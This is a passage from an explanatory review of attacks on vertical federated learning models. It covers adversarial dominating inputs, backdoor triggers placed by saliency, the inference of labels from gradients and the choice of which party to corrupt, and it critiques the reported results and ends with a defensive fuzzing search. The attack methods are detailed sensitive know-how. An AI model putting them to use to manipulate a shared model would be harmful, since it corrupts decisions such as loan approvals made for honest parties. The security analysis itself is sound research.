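| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.145 | 50% |
| 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.053 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.003 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.00008 | 100% |
| −6 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.00008 | 0% |

The last two columns correspond to two definitions of an adversarial dominating input (ADI). The formal definition, given earlier, requires the variance over the bank's inputs to be at most a small number ε. Because an analyst rarely knows the whole distribution of those inputs, Pang and colleagues also use a practical test based on the dominated proportion, which is the share of the other party's test inputs for which the joint model gives the attacker's chosen label. Under this test, an ADI must have a dominated proportion of at least 95%, or 99% under a stricter threshold.

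The two definitions can disagree. With repayment as the chosen label, a = 2.1 passes the practical test, although the bank's records still move the score between 0.98 and 0.52. At a = −6 the variance is tiny, but the model never predicts repayment. A low variance guarantees the label only if the average score is well above the cut-off. For example, with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most about 0.6% of the bank's records can bring the score down to 0.5 or below.

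The practical test also allows a few exceptions, which may be the records that matter most. In the earlier example with two groups, 2% of the bank's customers had a fraud record and b close to −10. A lender that sends a = 6 gets a prediction of repayment for the other 98%. This input passes the test at the 95% threshold and fails at 99%, yet the bank's data still prevent a prediction of repayment for every customer with a fraud record.

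### How an ADI differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify it. If the bank sends b = −2 for one customer, a lender can turn the refusal into an approval by sending a = 2.1. The same value fails for a customer with b = −4, whose score would be only 0.13. An ADI, by contrast, has to work for nearly all the records the bank might send, although the attacker controls only its own share of the features.

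A universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a model misclassify many different images, is more similar to an ADI. Pang and colleagues created these perturbations for a joint model that classified handwritten digits, with each party holding half of the image. The perturbations fooled the model about 90% of the time. But when the attacker applied them to its own half, none of its inputs reached a dominated proportion of 95%, and only 0.21% reached 90%. A universal perturbation can succeed even if the wrong label varies from image to image, whereas an ADI has to produce the same label throughout.

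### What the attacker minimises

The attacker's search combines the two penalties described earlier into one sum, which it makes small for a sample of the other party's records:

α · saliency(bank) + β · loss(target label)

The weights α and β set the balance between the two. When Pang and colleagues limited the changes, they penalized large steps and capped the total change in each feature at its variance in the training data.

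A variance is in squared units, so this limit depends on how a party scales its features, and a "limited" change can be large. If incomes are measured in thousands of dollars and have a standard deviation of 20, their variance is 400, and the limit would allow a change of 400 thousand dollars, or 20 standard deviations. If the incomes were standardized to a variance of 1, the limit would allow a change of one standard deviation.

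In two-class HeteroLR, the saliency term is nearly redundant. When the score is above 0.5, raising a lowers both the loss and the bank's saliency. Below 0.5, raising a still lowers the loss but increases the saliency. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the score and the bank's absolute weights add up to 1.3, as before, raising a lowers the weighted sum of the two terms at every score when α is less than about six times β. The lender would then send a large positive a with or without the saliency term.

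#### Why a small sample is enough

The attack must work against thousands of the other party's records, but surprisingly, the main experiments used only 20. To investigate, Pang and colleagues took ten of the attacker's inputs and calculated the change each one needed for each of the other party's test records. These changes mostly pointed in similar directions. Changes rebuilt from only the five most important directions still achieved dominating rates of over 80% on the digits and close to 100% on small colour photographs.

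In two-class HeteroLR, the lender's features affect the score only through the sum a, so the direction that raises the score fastest is the same whatever the bank sends. In a split network (SplitNN), the best direction can depend on the bank's embedding, so a larger sample should help more.

### Does a dominating input always exist?

Pang and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, the attacker has an input that keeps the variance at or below ε. They assume that the attacker can send values of any size and that the model gives its input some weight. For HeteroLR, they start from an exact formula, where m is the average score over the bank's records:

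variance = m(1 − m) − average of s(1 − s)

As a falls towards minus infinity, every score approaches zero and both terms vanish. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so the terms also vanish as a rises, and the lender can therefore force either label. In the running example with a = 6, the formula gives 0.00908 − 0.00900 = 0.00008.

They then approximate the bank's data with a mixture of normal distributions, and the sigmoid and its slope with two separate normal curves. The resulting variance formula is numerically unreliable. If every bank record has b = 0 and the lender sends a = 6, the true variance is zero, but the formula gives about −0.00007, which is impossible for a variance. The conclusion is still correct and has a simpler proof. If b always lies between −10 and +2, sending a = 16 puts every score between 0.9975 and 1, so the variance is at most about 0.000002.

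#### A split network with one ReLU layer

The proof is weaker for SplitNN. It covers a server model with a single layer, whose score for the target label is ReLU(a + b), where a and b are now weighted sums of the two embeddings. Sending a towards minus infinity keeps this score at zero. The variance falls to zero, but zero is also the lowest score the label can get, so the attacker has ruled the label out instead of forcing the model to predict it.

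A large positive a can force the label without meeting the formal definition of an ADI. Suppose the server gives "approve" a score of ReLU(a + b) and "reject" a score of ReLU(−a − b). If a = 20 and b is +2 or −2, "approve" scores 22 or 18 and "reject" scores zero, so the dominated proportion is 100%. But the variance of the approval score is still 4, the same as the variance of b, and the score still changes by one unit per unit of b. Converting the scores into probabilities would remove nearly all of this variation, so whether the input counts as an ADI depends on which output the analyst uses.

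The proof also assumes that a can take any value. Embedding entries from a ReLU cannot be negative, so a can fall without limit only if the server gives some of them negative weights. If the local model's outputs are bounded, a cannot have an unlimited range. The proof covers only one-layer server models, but three of the tested systems had server models with several layers.

Some designs make it easier for one party to dominate. If embeddings are merged by the maximum rule, a lender only needs to supply the larger entry at every position. Under the product rule, a lender can make the merged embedding all zeros by submitting zeros, although it cannot choose which label results. Decision trees can limit an attacker. Pang and colleagues note that a party holding some of a tree's nodes cannot control predictions for customers who never reach those nodes.

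#### Limited changes

With limits on the changes, an ADI may not exist. Pang and colleagues offer a sufficient condition for HeteroLR, but it appears to contain an error. Let p be their upper bound on the average score in any group of bank customers, for any input the attacker may send, and let K be the number of groups. They show that the variance is below p − p²/K. For this to guarantee a variance of at most ε, p must satisfy

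p ≤ [K − √(K² − 4εK)] / 2

The printed condition has a plus sign where the first minus sign should be. With two groups and ε = 0.01, the minus sign gives a limit of about 0.01, while the plus sign gives 1.99. Since p is never above 1, the condition with the plus sign would always hold, and every ordinary input would count as dominating.

The corrected condition is valid but stricter than necessary. Because p covers every input the attacker may send, the condition holds only if all of them dominate, including the unaltered one, whereas the attack needs only one that does. In the running example, the lender needs to move a from 0 to about 3.4 to bring the variance below 0.01. If a could go no higher than 3, the variance would still be 0.017, so whether the attack is possible depends on the model's weights and the permitted changes. The experiments are better evidence than the proof on whether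 the attack is possible.

### Success on six datasets

Pang and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of access. The black-box attacker has only the joint predictions and a few records from colluding customers, and estimates the derivatives by finite differences. The white-box attacker, included as a baseline, also has the true gradients through the other party's model.

The success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs that the search turned into ADIs. These are the results with limited changes.

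| Dataset | White-box, 95% | Black-box, 95% | White-box, 99% | Black-box, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with text tags (NUS-WIDE) | 42.8% | 40.0% | 22.0% | 32.8% |
| Credit records (Credit) | 87.6% | 54.1% | 52.6% | 41.1% |
| Vehicles (Vehicle) | 87.9% | 87.1% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34.5% | 33.9% | 16.7% | 4.85% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 98.9% | 91.3% | 44.3% | 43.8% |

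In visual question answering, an attack succeeded only if the image forced the same answer to every question asked about it. The success rate was 14.2% for the white-box attack and 10.9% for the black-box attack.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the share of the other party's inputs that an altered input must control to count as a success. In the white-box attack on the digits, the average altered input controlled 90.91% of the other party's inputs, but only 34.5% of the altered inputs passed the 95% threshold. For the small photographs the average was 98.45%, so nearly all the altered inputs passed at 95% but fewer than half passed at 99%.

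Pang and colleagues suggest that digits and photographs differ because half of a complex photograph gives the model little information, so the other half can easily override it, while half of a digit is often informative. But the attack on photographs may also have been easier because the attacker altered the output of an image network instead of the pixels, and the altered numbers need not correspond to any possible picture.

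#### When the attacker has none of the bank's records

The researchers repeated the black-box attack with 20 made-up records, spread evenly over the range of each of the other party's features. At the 95% threshold, the success rate fell from 33.9% to 15.5% on the digits and from 91.3% to 69.3% on the small photographs, but barely changed on the credit data, from 54.1% to 54.0%. The credit result is consistent with two-class HeteroLR, in which the bank's records do not affect the best direction for the lender.

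This version still requires the joint model's output for each made-up record, so someone would have to get the records into the bank's database. Pang and colleagues also say that the attack fails if the attacker knows nothing about the other party's data, not even the range.

#### Comparison with adversarial examples and random inputs

Across the six datasets, the average success rate was 58.79% for ADIs, 3.44% for adversarial examples and 10.63% for random inputs. The average dominated proportion was 82.39% for ADIs, 42.29% for adversarial examples and 42.70% for random inputs. Adversarial examples therefore controlled the model no better than random inputs did.

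The 58.79% average is slightly too low because the comparison lists 74.8% for the vehicle data under the 95% threshold, which is actually the result at 99%. The correct figure, 87.9%, raises the average to about 61%. More importantly, these are white-box results. The black-box attack, which Pang and colleagues present as the realistic one, averages about 53%.

On the credit data, the black-box attack's advantage over random inputs nearly disappears. The attack dominated the model 54.1% of the time, compared with 52.7% for random inputs. A quarter of the unaltered inputs already passed the 95% threshold. The comparison isn't exact because the random inputs could take any values in the range of the attacker's features, while the attack had to stay near a real customer's record. Even so, a lender could apparently do almost as well by sending random values, as long as it didn't care which label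 they produced or how odd they looked.

The adversarial examples were also a weak baseline. The researchers made them with FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient, and optimised each against a single record from the other party. The ADI search takes many steps against 20 records and also penalises saliency. Any of these differences could explain its higher success.

### The share of features and the number of parties

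A party with more of the features can dominate more easily, sometimes without altering its input. Pang and colleagues retrained the digit model with different splits of the image's 28 columns and counted how many unaltered inputs passed the 95% threshold.

| Columns, attacker / other party | Attacker's inputs that dominate | Other party's inputs that dominate | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 20 | 0% | 94.30% | 97.55% |
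| 11 / 17 | 0% | 20.49% | 97.81% |
| 14 / 14 | 0.87% | 0.43% | 97.78% |
| 16 / 12 | 5.79% | 0% | 98.01% |
| 18 / 10 | 50.40% | 0% | 98.20% |
| 19 / 9 | 72.40% | 0% | 97.62% |

When the attacker held 18 of the 28 columns of the digit images instead of 16, its rate rose from about 6% to 50%. Accuracy hardly changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the shift. The trend was similar but less steep for the small photographs, where the attacker's rate reached 36.2% with about two thirds of the features. The success rate of deliberate attacks also rose, approaching 100% once the attacker held 18 columns of the digit images or half of the features of the photographs.

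The researchers attribute this to the weights, which tend to be about the same size for both parties, so a party with more features can move the output further with a change of the same overall size. This explains the attacks better than it explains why unaltered inputs can dominate. Those may dominate simply because 19 columns usually show enough of a digit to identify it. If so, the number of features is only a rough guide to the risk, since a few columns can hold most of the information.

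Attacks became harder as the number of parties grew. These are the white-box success rates at the 95% threshold.

| Number of parties | Digits, limited changes | Digits, no limits | Photographs, limited changes | Photographs, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.5% | 92.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 56.0% | 51.2% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 48.0% | 49.3% | 64.4% |

As the number of parties grew, the attacker's share of each digit shrank from 14 columns to 11 and then eight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of parties from that of the attacker's share of the features. Even without limits, the search failed for more than half of the digits with five parties, so the existence proof does not guarantee a working attack. The search may have stopped too early, or no input may have been able to force the chosen label.

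Dominance also depends on the other parties sending ordinary data. When both parties in the digit model sent ADIs, one party determined about 70% of the predictions and the other determined the rest. When two of five parties were attackers, one or the other determined 93.48% of the predictions on the digits and 90.38% on the photographs. In HeteroLR, opposing attackers can cancel each other out, since a = 6 and b = −6 give a score of 0.5.

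### Attacks that never query the joint model

The two later attacks, PGAC (the image version by Liu and Jiang) and SGAC (the graph version by Liu and colleagues), search on an imitation of the server model. In both, the attacker is a party that neither holds the labels nor runs the server. If the lender held the repayment records and ran the server, the bank would be the attacker.

Neither attack uses the other parties' records or labelled examples from the training data, but both rely on other information:

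- the attacker's own data and trained local model
- the gradients that the server sent it during training
- a labelled collection from another source, which must include all the classes in the joint task

The attacker must also know that its target class appears in both collections. The outside collection might contain a shop's product photographs, for example, while the joint model handles webcam images of the same kinds of object. Liu and Jiang used 100 labelled images per class by default, but with only 20 per class the success rate on one dataset was still 85.31%. A suitable collection may be harder to find for bank records, because columns differ from one institution to another.

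The attacker matches the imitation to the gradients it received and gives less weight to classes that seem absent from the joint task. It then makes stand-ins for the other parties' inputs by emphasising influential parts of the outside data, and uses them in its search. PGAC alters the attacker's images, while SGAC alters the embedding that the attacker sends to the server.

| | PGAC | SGAC |
|---|---|---|
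| Success reported in the abstract or introduction | 96.33% | 87.38% |
| Success in the default setting, three datasets | 89.44% to 95.60% | 80.83% to 85.60% |
| Predictions on which imitation and server agree | 83.78% to 91.84% | 73.17% to 78.63% |
| Success with 32 other parties that lack labels | 85.18% | 75.27% |

The two headline figures each come from a particular choice of local model on one dataset, so the default results are more representative. PGAC's success rate with many parties is surprisingly high. It obtained the attacker's label in 85% of cases, even though the attacker held only about 1.5% of the features. By contrast, the earlier attack's success rate on the digits fell to 3.2% with five parties.

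#### A different measure of success

Part of this contrast comes from how the papers count success. Liu and Jiang, like Liu and colleagues, report the share of test cases in which the server returns the attacker's label. Pang and colleagues report the share of altered inputs that control at least 95% of the other party's records. In their white-box attack on the digits, an altered input controlled 90.91% of those records on average, and 34.5% of altered inputs reached the 95% threshold. The 96.33% for PGAC is therefore not directly comparable with the 34.5%.

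The newer measure may not test domination. Its formula averages over test cases without specifying whether each altered input is paired with many inputs from the other parties or only with the one from the same image or graph node. If it is paired only with the matching input, the result measures ordinary adversarial examples. It is also unclear whether the average includes cases that already belonged to the target class, which would count as successes without any attack.

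Both attacks use a maximum change of 15, which is small for a pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. But an embedding has no fixed scale, so in SGAC the same limit could allow a change far outside the normal range.

Both papers report large gains over earlier attacks that had been adapted to work without the information they were designed to use. For instance, Liu and Jiang adapted the attack by Pang and colleagues by replacing its queries and real test records with an imitation model and outside images. The adapted attack's success rate on their main dataset was 63.77%, compared with 95.60% for PGAC. This comparison is fair for an attacker who can't make queries, but it does not show that PGAC would beat the original attack when queries are possible.

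### Does the saliency term matter?

All three attacks penalise the other parties' saliency, but none of the papers tests the same attack without that penalty. Liu and Jiang tested three other components, and success fell from 95.60% to 83.77% when they removed the emphasised stand-ins and to 52.71% when they removed all three. Liu and colleagues found that removing "saliency masking" of graph nodes or edges lowered success by about 12 percentage points. Despite its name, this step selects which parts of the outside graph go into the stand-ins, and removing it left the penalty in place.

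A direct test would set α to zero and keep the records, limits and number of search steps the same. It should compare both the success rate and the variance over the other parties' inputs, because the penalty could reduce their influence without changing any labels. In two-class HeteroLR, the penalty should make little difference, as explained earlier. It could matter more in a split network that returns raw scores, where a large margin can keep the label from changing while the other party's saliency stays high. If the network returns probabilities, saliency is already low when the prediction is confident, so most of the attack's success may come from the loss alone.

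## How do attackers use saliency to choose a target?

An attacker who cannot change everything can use gradients to choose which features to alter and which examples to practise on. If the attacker could take over any of several parties, gradients can also help choose which one to corrupt. The evidence that gradients help is clearest for choosing features, but even that evidence rests largely on one comparison on one dataset.

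### Which features to alter

Attackers have ranked features by their derivatives since at least 2015, when Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described the Jacobian-based saliency map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every feature. Once the attacker has picked a target class, each feature gets a rating:

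rating = rate for the target class × |combined rate for all other classes|

The rating is zero if raising the feature would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the others. If each unit of a feature adds 0.5 to the raw score for "approve" and subtracts 0.4 from "reject", its rating is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Another feature adds 0.9 to "approve" but also 0.3 to "reject", so its rating is zero despite its larger gradient for approval. The attacker pushes the highest-rated features to their limits, recalculates the table and repeats. On handwritten digits, this produced the chosen label 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels on average. The calculation needs the complete trained model, which no single party to a split network has.

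Later attackers used a similar saliency map to decide where to place a backdoor trigger. In a backdoor attack, a dishonest party adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of its training records so that the trained model outputs the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. In *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), the attacker cannot see the server model, so it trains a substitute on its own embeddings of a few labelled images (40 for CIFAR-10). It then calculates the gradient, or how fast the substitute's classification loss changes with each pixel. It slides a window of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels over its half of the image and puts the trigger where the average gradient is largest.

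When attackers used the saliency map to place the trigger, the attack succeeded on 85% of the CIFAR-10 test images that carried it. With random placement, it succeeded on 62%. The model's ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 77% and 78%. This is good evidence that placement matters, but it doesn't show that attackers need gradients to find a good position. The random result is an average over five runs, and many random positions fall on background near the edge of a picture. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule, such as always placing the trigger in the middle.

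Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, used that rule without a saliency map for a different attack, also named BadVFL. They compared placing the trigger in the centre of the picture with placing it in the upper left and lower right corners, and the centre was clearly best. They attribute this to the centre contributing more to the classification and the trigger covering up what was there. On film reviews, the position mattered less, and the beginning and end of the text worked slightly better than the middle.

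Xuan and colleagues reached 95% on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 square in the centre, so a high success rate evidently doesn't require a saliency map. According to the two papers, both attacks altered about 500 training images, but the attacks differed in other ways that could explain the gap.

If the attack works because it covers the original pixels, a gradient is also an indirect way to find the best position, because it measures the effect of small changes and a white square is a large one. The attacker could instead cover each of the 336 windows in turn and measure the effect on its substitute model. That takes 336 runs per image, all on the attacker's own computer.

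Naseri and colleagues did not use a saliency map for tabular data, which is closer to the case of a bank and a lender. On advertising records, the attacker set half of its numerical features to a fixed value outside the normal range, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Saliency computed on ordinary records would reveal little about such values, for the same reason that it misses dormant triggers.

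#### Ranking the entries of an embedding

In *VILLAIN*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) added the trigger to the embedding instead of the raw data. They chose the entries of the embedding with the highest standard deviation across records, which the attacker can calculate from its own embeddings alone. Bai and colleagues call these the most important entries, but the reason they give for choosing them is that an added value is harder to notice in an entry that already varies a lot.

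An entry can vary a lot and still have little influence on the output. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 2 and a weight of 0.1 in the server model, while another has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 1. The first ranks higher, but adding 0.4 to it changes the server's sum by only 0.04, while adding 0.4 to the second changes the sum by 0.4. Bai and colleagues tested several parts of their trigger design but did not test the choice of entries separately, so the benefit of this ranking over a random choice is unknown. There is no benefit with their largest trigger, because it covers all 64 entries.

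Gradients may matter less for backdoors than for attacks on a finished model, because the server keeps training its model after the attacker places the trigger. A saliency map made beforehand describes a model that has not yet learned the trigger. An entry with a small weight at that point can have a large one by the end of training, because nearly all the records that carry the trigger there have the attacker's label.

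### Which examples to practise on

A backdoor attacker who cannot change labels has to put the trigger on records that already have the target label. In VFL, it usually doesn't know which those are. The gradients that the server returns during training can give them away. In a two-class model with a single weighted sum, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to a party's embedding is

(s − y) · w

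where s is the predicted probability of repayment, y is 1 for customers who repaid and 0 for the rest, and w is the list of weights on that party's embedding. For everyone who repaid, s − y is negative, so all their gradients point the same way. The gradients of the others point the opposite way. An attacker who knows that one particular customer repaid can therefore sort the rest.

The pattern is less clear with more classes and more layers. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) skips the first round of training, when the weights are still close to random, and averages the similarity of the gradients over several later rounds. With a three-layer server model on CIFAR-10, every record this method selected had the target label. In the same test, the figure was 75% for the method of Xuan and colleagues and 15% for that of Bai and colleagues, who had reported 96% in their own experiments, so such results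 depend a lot on the set-up. Unlike a party's saliency score, these gradients describe changes in the training error, and they reveal labels because that error depends on the true label.

How the attacker alters the selected records can matter more than where it puts the trigger. Xuan and colleagues replaced the attacker's part of each record with data from a randomly chosen record before adding the trigger, so the trigger was the only thing the altered records reliably shared. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 95% with this step and 46% without it.

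#### Stand-ins for the other parties' inputs

In PGAC, the attack by Liu and Jiang, the attacker has none of the other parties' data and so practises on stand-ins made from outside images. The attacker tries to make these stand-ins as influential as possible, assuming that an input that overrides them will also override less influential inputs.

To find the influential regions, PGAC uses Grad-CAM, a method that marks areas of an image instead of single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of coarse maps, each showing where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works in three steps:

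1. For each map, it averages the derivative of the class score over all positions. The average is the map's weight.
2. At each position, it multiplies the maps' values by their weights and adds them up.
3. It replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the result to the size of the image.

With two maps weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their values are 2 and 1 gets 0.8. Negative sums are set to zero, so a position with values 0 and 3 gets zero instead of −0.6.

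PGAC removes the part of this heat map below a threshold, blends the rest into the original image, adds some noise, and makes copies at decreasing strengths (full, half, quarter and so on). Four thresholds and three strengths would turn each outside image into 12 stand-ins.

The printed formula for the threshold appears to be reversed. With heat values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, it keeps 0.1 and 0.3 and removes 0.8, although the text describes it as suppressing low values. If the code followed the formula, the stand-ins would emphasise the least influential regions. The stand-ins did help in the tests reported earlier, but those tests do not show whether the improvement came from the saliency map or from the greater variety of examples.

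It is also unclear whose influence the saliency map measures. PGAC uses the attacker's local model, the only one available, both to calculate the map and to process the stand-ins. This is reasonable when every party holds part of the same photograph. But a bank's network would turn account records into embeddings very different from those a lender's network makes from shopping data, and the lender would have no way to check how closely they match. SGAC, Liu and colleagues' version for graphs, works the same way but selects salient nodes and links instead of image regions.

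### Which party to corrupt

Suppose an outsider can take over one of three parties that help a lender score applicants: a bank, a phone company or a shop. The outsider wants to turn refusals into approvals. Each party supplies one number, and the model approves an applicant if the following sum is above zero:

lender's part + 2 · bank + 0.5 · phone + 3 · ReLU(shop − 1)

Five refused applicants have sums of −0.3, −0.9, −1.5, −1.8 and −2.5. The shop's number is 0 for all of them, so its term is zero. The server accepts a rise of at most 0.2 in the bank's number, 4 in the phone company's and 3 in the shop's.

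| Party | Derivative of the sum | Derivative × allowed rise | Actual largest rise in the sum | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 of 5 |
| Phone company | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Shop | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 of 5 |

The ranking by gradient is the reverse of the ranking by decisions changed. Multiplying each derivative by the allowed range of that party's number corrects the order of the bank and the phone company but still puts the shop last, because the shop's number has no effect until it passes 1.

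An attacker who wants to target two parties at once can also miss an effective pair by ranking parties individually. Suppose two parties both report an applicant's income and the model uses the lower figure. If the figures are equal, raising only one has no effect, so both parties would rank low, even though raising both figures could change the decision.

Researchers who publish attacks rarely examine this choice. When Bai and colleagues divided the data among up to 16 parties, they always made the middle party the attacker. If that party held the central strip of each photograph, it probably had more of the object than the parties at the edges, so the results may be better than a typical party could achieve. Naseri and colleagues compared one attacker with two among ten parties. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with one and 78% with two, but the two had to divide the same 5 × 5 trigger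 between them, so the test provides little evidence of what a second party could add with its own trigger.

#### Trial and error as a bandit problem

*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which parties to corrupt as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the attacker learns from experience. The problem is named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns something and gives information about that machine, so the gambler must balance trying machines that might turn out better against playing the one that has paid best so far.

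Here an arm is a set of parties that the attacker could corrupt together. In each round, the attacker picks a set and searches for altered inputs that change the joint predictions. The reward is the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker who can corrupt two of ten parties has 45 arms, but one who can corrupt five of twenty has 15,504, far too many to try each one repeatedly.

Their method builds on Thompson sampling, which estimates each arm's average reward and how uncertain that estimate is. Every round, it draws a random value for each arm from the range of plausible averages, then plays the arm with the highest draw. Arms that have been tried only a few times have wide ranges, so they sometimes get the highest draw and are played again. Yao and colleagues narrowed the search by also estimating the highest reward each arm can be expected to give. The method leaves an arm out of the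 round's draw if that reward is below the leading arm's average. They proved a limit on the reward lost while learning, and in experiments on several kinds of VFL task the method efficiently found the set with the highest success rate.

Trial and error can beat a gradient ranking because it measures the reward, which is what the attacker wants. The reward reflects the allowed ranges, thresholds like the shop's, and combinations that work only together. In the example above, one attack through each party on the five applicants would give rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the attacker would pick the shop without knowing any derivative.

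The method has its own drawbacks. Rewards are noisy, so similar sets take many rounds to tell apart. With 20 attempts in a round, a set that succeeds half of the time could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The attacker must also be able to switch between sets of parties and see the results, and each failed attempt could attract attention. The reward also depends on how well the attacker searches for altered inputs. If the search stopped before the shop's number passed 1, the best set would look worthless.

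### Raising the saliency of a weak party

An attacker that is already one of the parties can't switch to a more influential one, but it may be able to increase its own influence. Bai and colleagues had the attacker raise the learning rate of its local model. According to He and Chang, this can make training unstable. They propose pre-training the local model before joint training begins, because they expected the server model to rely more on a party whose embeddings separate the classes well from the start. The attacker pre-trains on its own unlabelled records, for example by teaching its network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same record.

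To test this, they measured each party's saliency as

‖ gradient of the true class's raw score × embedding ‖

where the multiplication is entry by entry. Unlike a plain gradient at the embedding, this measure doesn't change if a party halves its embedding and the server doubles the weights. It does give zero to any entry that is currently zero, however steep the gradient there. With two parties and no attack under way, the pre-trained party had higher saliency than the party with the labels on all five datasets once training had settled.

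The table gives the attack's success rate without and with pre-training on three sets of photographs. In every case the attacker already knew some records with the target label.

| Dataset | Two parties, without | Two parties, with | Four parties, without | Four parties, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 99.8% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.6% | 85.0% | 28.4% | 44.4% |
| ImageNette | 85.6% | 99.3% | 57.7% | 91.6% |

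Pre-training helped a great deal with two parties. With four, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where each party held a strip only eight pixels wide. He and Chang suggest that such strips contain too little information for pre-training to help. The benefit remained on ImageNette, whose images are larger. On the two tabular datasets, the two-party attack succeeded more than 96% of the time without pre-training.

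These results fit the idea that higher saliency makes an attack stronger, but they don't isolate the effect of saliency. Pre-training also improved the model's ordinary accuracy from 47.3% to 51.5% on CIFAR-100, so better embeddings might have helped the attack in other ways.

The attacker's share of the data still mattered. When it held less than about 30% of each image and one other party held the rest, the attack did poorly on all three datasets, falling below 50% on ImageNette. This is surprising because the attack reached 91.6% with four equal parties, where the attacker held only a quarter. He and Chang think the server comes to depend on a single dominant partner in a way it doesn't depend on three smaller ones. Part of the difference may also be because the attacker had to infer the labels in the test with unequal shares.

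### What this means for ranking parties by exposure

A defender who ranked the three parties in the example by gradient would guard the bank and ignore the shop, even though an attacker could reverse only one refusal through the bank and all five through the shop. A better ranking counts the decisions that each party could change within the range of values the server accepts. The defender can measure this more easily than an attacker can, because the parties can cooperate and nobody has to avoid detection. If there are few parties, the defender doesn't need a bandit method. With four parties, only 14 sets of compromised parties leave at least one party honest, so the defender can test them all.

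The test has to search the whole accepted range, including values that no real customer has. The defender should repeat it whenever the model is retrained, because a party can gain influence through the way it trains its own network. The range may be the easiest thing to change. If the server refused any value above 1 from the shop, the shop could no longer reverse any refusals, but every gradient in the table would stay the same.

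## Can saliency scores help to defend a joint model?

Pang and colleagues use the saliency score for defence as well as attack. Before release, honest parties search their own model for dominating inputs, using a falling score to choose which inputs to examine further. After release, a bank could also monitor its score and treat a sudden drop as an alarm. The published experiments tested only the search, and the logistic regression example gives reasons to doubt that the alarm would work.

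### Searching for dominating inputs before release

Software testers often use fuzzing. They run a program on many altered inputs and keep altering the ones that reach code no earlier input had reached. Pang and colleagues replaced this measure of progress with the bank's saliency score. The lender plays the attacker, and the bank supplies 20 of its own records without showing them to the lender. The search repeats four steps:

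1. The lender picks one of its ordinary inputs, the seed, and notes the label that the joint model gives it.
2. It adds some random noise to the seed.
3. It tries the altered input with each of the 20 bank records. When the model returns the noted label, the lender strengthens the features that mattered most for the prediction. When the model returns another label, the lender weakens features that mattered this time but not originally.
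4. If all 20 records lead to the noted label, the lender records the input as dominating. Otherwise, it keeps the input for further changes if the bank reports a lower saliency score than before.

Twenty records are too few to confirm that an input dominates. An input that controls only 90% of the bank's records has a 12% chance of passing on all 20. To be 95% sure that an input controls at least 95% of the records, a tester needs 59 randomly chosen records with no failures. For at least 99%, the tester needs 299.

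The table shows the search results for two parties. Visual question answering has no result at 95% because, as before, an image must determine every answer.

| Dataset | Seeds | Hours | Found at 95% | Found at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with text tags (NUS-WIDE) | 1,000 | 12 | 176 | 98 |
| Credit records (Credit) | 500 | 2 | 235 | 136 |
| Vehicles (Vehicle) | 500 | 2 | 392 | 157 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | 12 | 113 | 86 |
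| Visual question answering (VQA v2.0) | 1,000 | 12 | – | 93 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 12 | 773 | 61 |

Pang and colleagues report a total of 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours. One campaign per dataset would take only 52 hours, so they apparently ran a separate campaign for each threshold. The total may therefore count some seeds twice.

The search finds some weaknesses but misses many. It turned 11% of the digit seeds into dominating inputs at the 95% threshold, while the white-box attack with limited changes succeeded on 34.5% of its inputs. On the small photographs, the figures were 77% and 98.9%. The search also had the easier task, because it tried to keep a label the model had already given, whereas the attack could aim for any label. So a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. With five parties, the search found only nine dominating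 inputs on the digits and 38 on the photographs.

It is also unclear how much the saliency scores contribute, since Pang and colleagues do not compare their search with the same search without the bank's reports. On the credit data, a quarter of ordinary inputs already dominate at the 95% threshold when unchanged. Unless the researchers excluded these inputs, about 125 of the 500 seeds would have counted as dominating from the start.

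The detailed protocol raises a further doubt about the credit result. It keeps an altered input only if the input gives the noted label for more of the bank's records than before and also raises the lender's saliency score relative to the bank's. In two-class joint logistic regression (HeteroLR), the ratio between the two scores never changes, so no altered input can meet the second condition if the protocol compares both parties' scores on the same pairs of inputs. Random noise and the adjustments in step 3 may have produced most of the new finds.

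The parties would have to take turns as the attacker, since the bank could dominate the lender too. Each turn also gives the attacking party a list of inputs that work, so the parties should fix the model before they use it.

### Retraining the model

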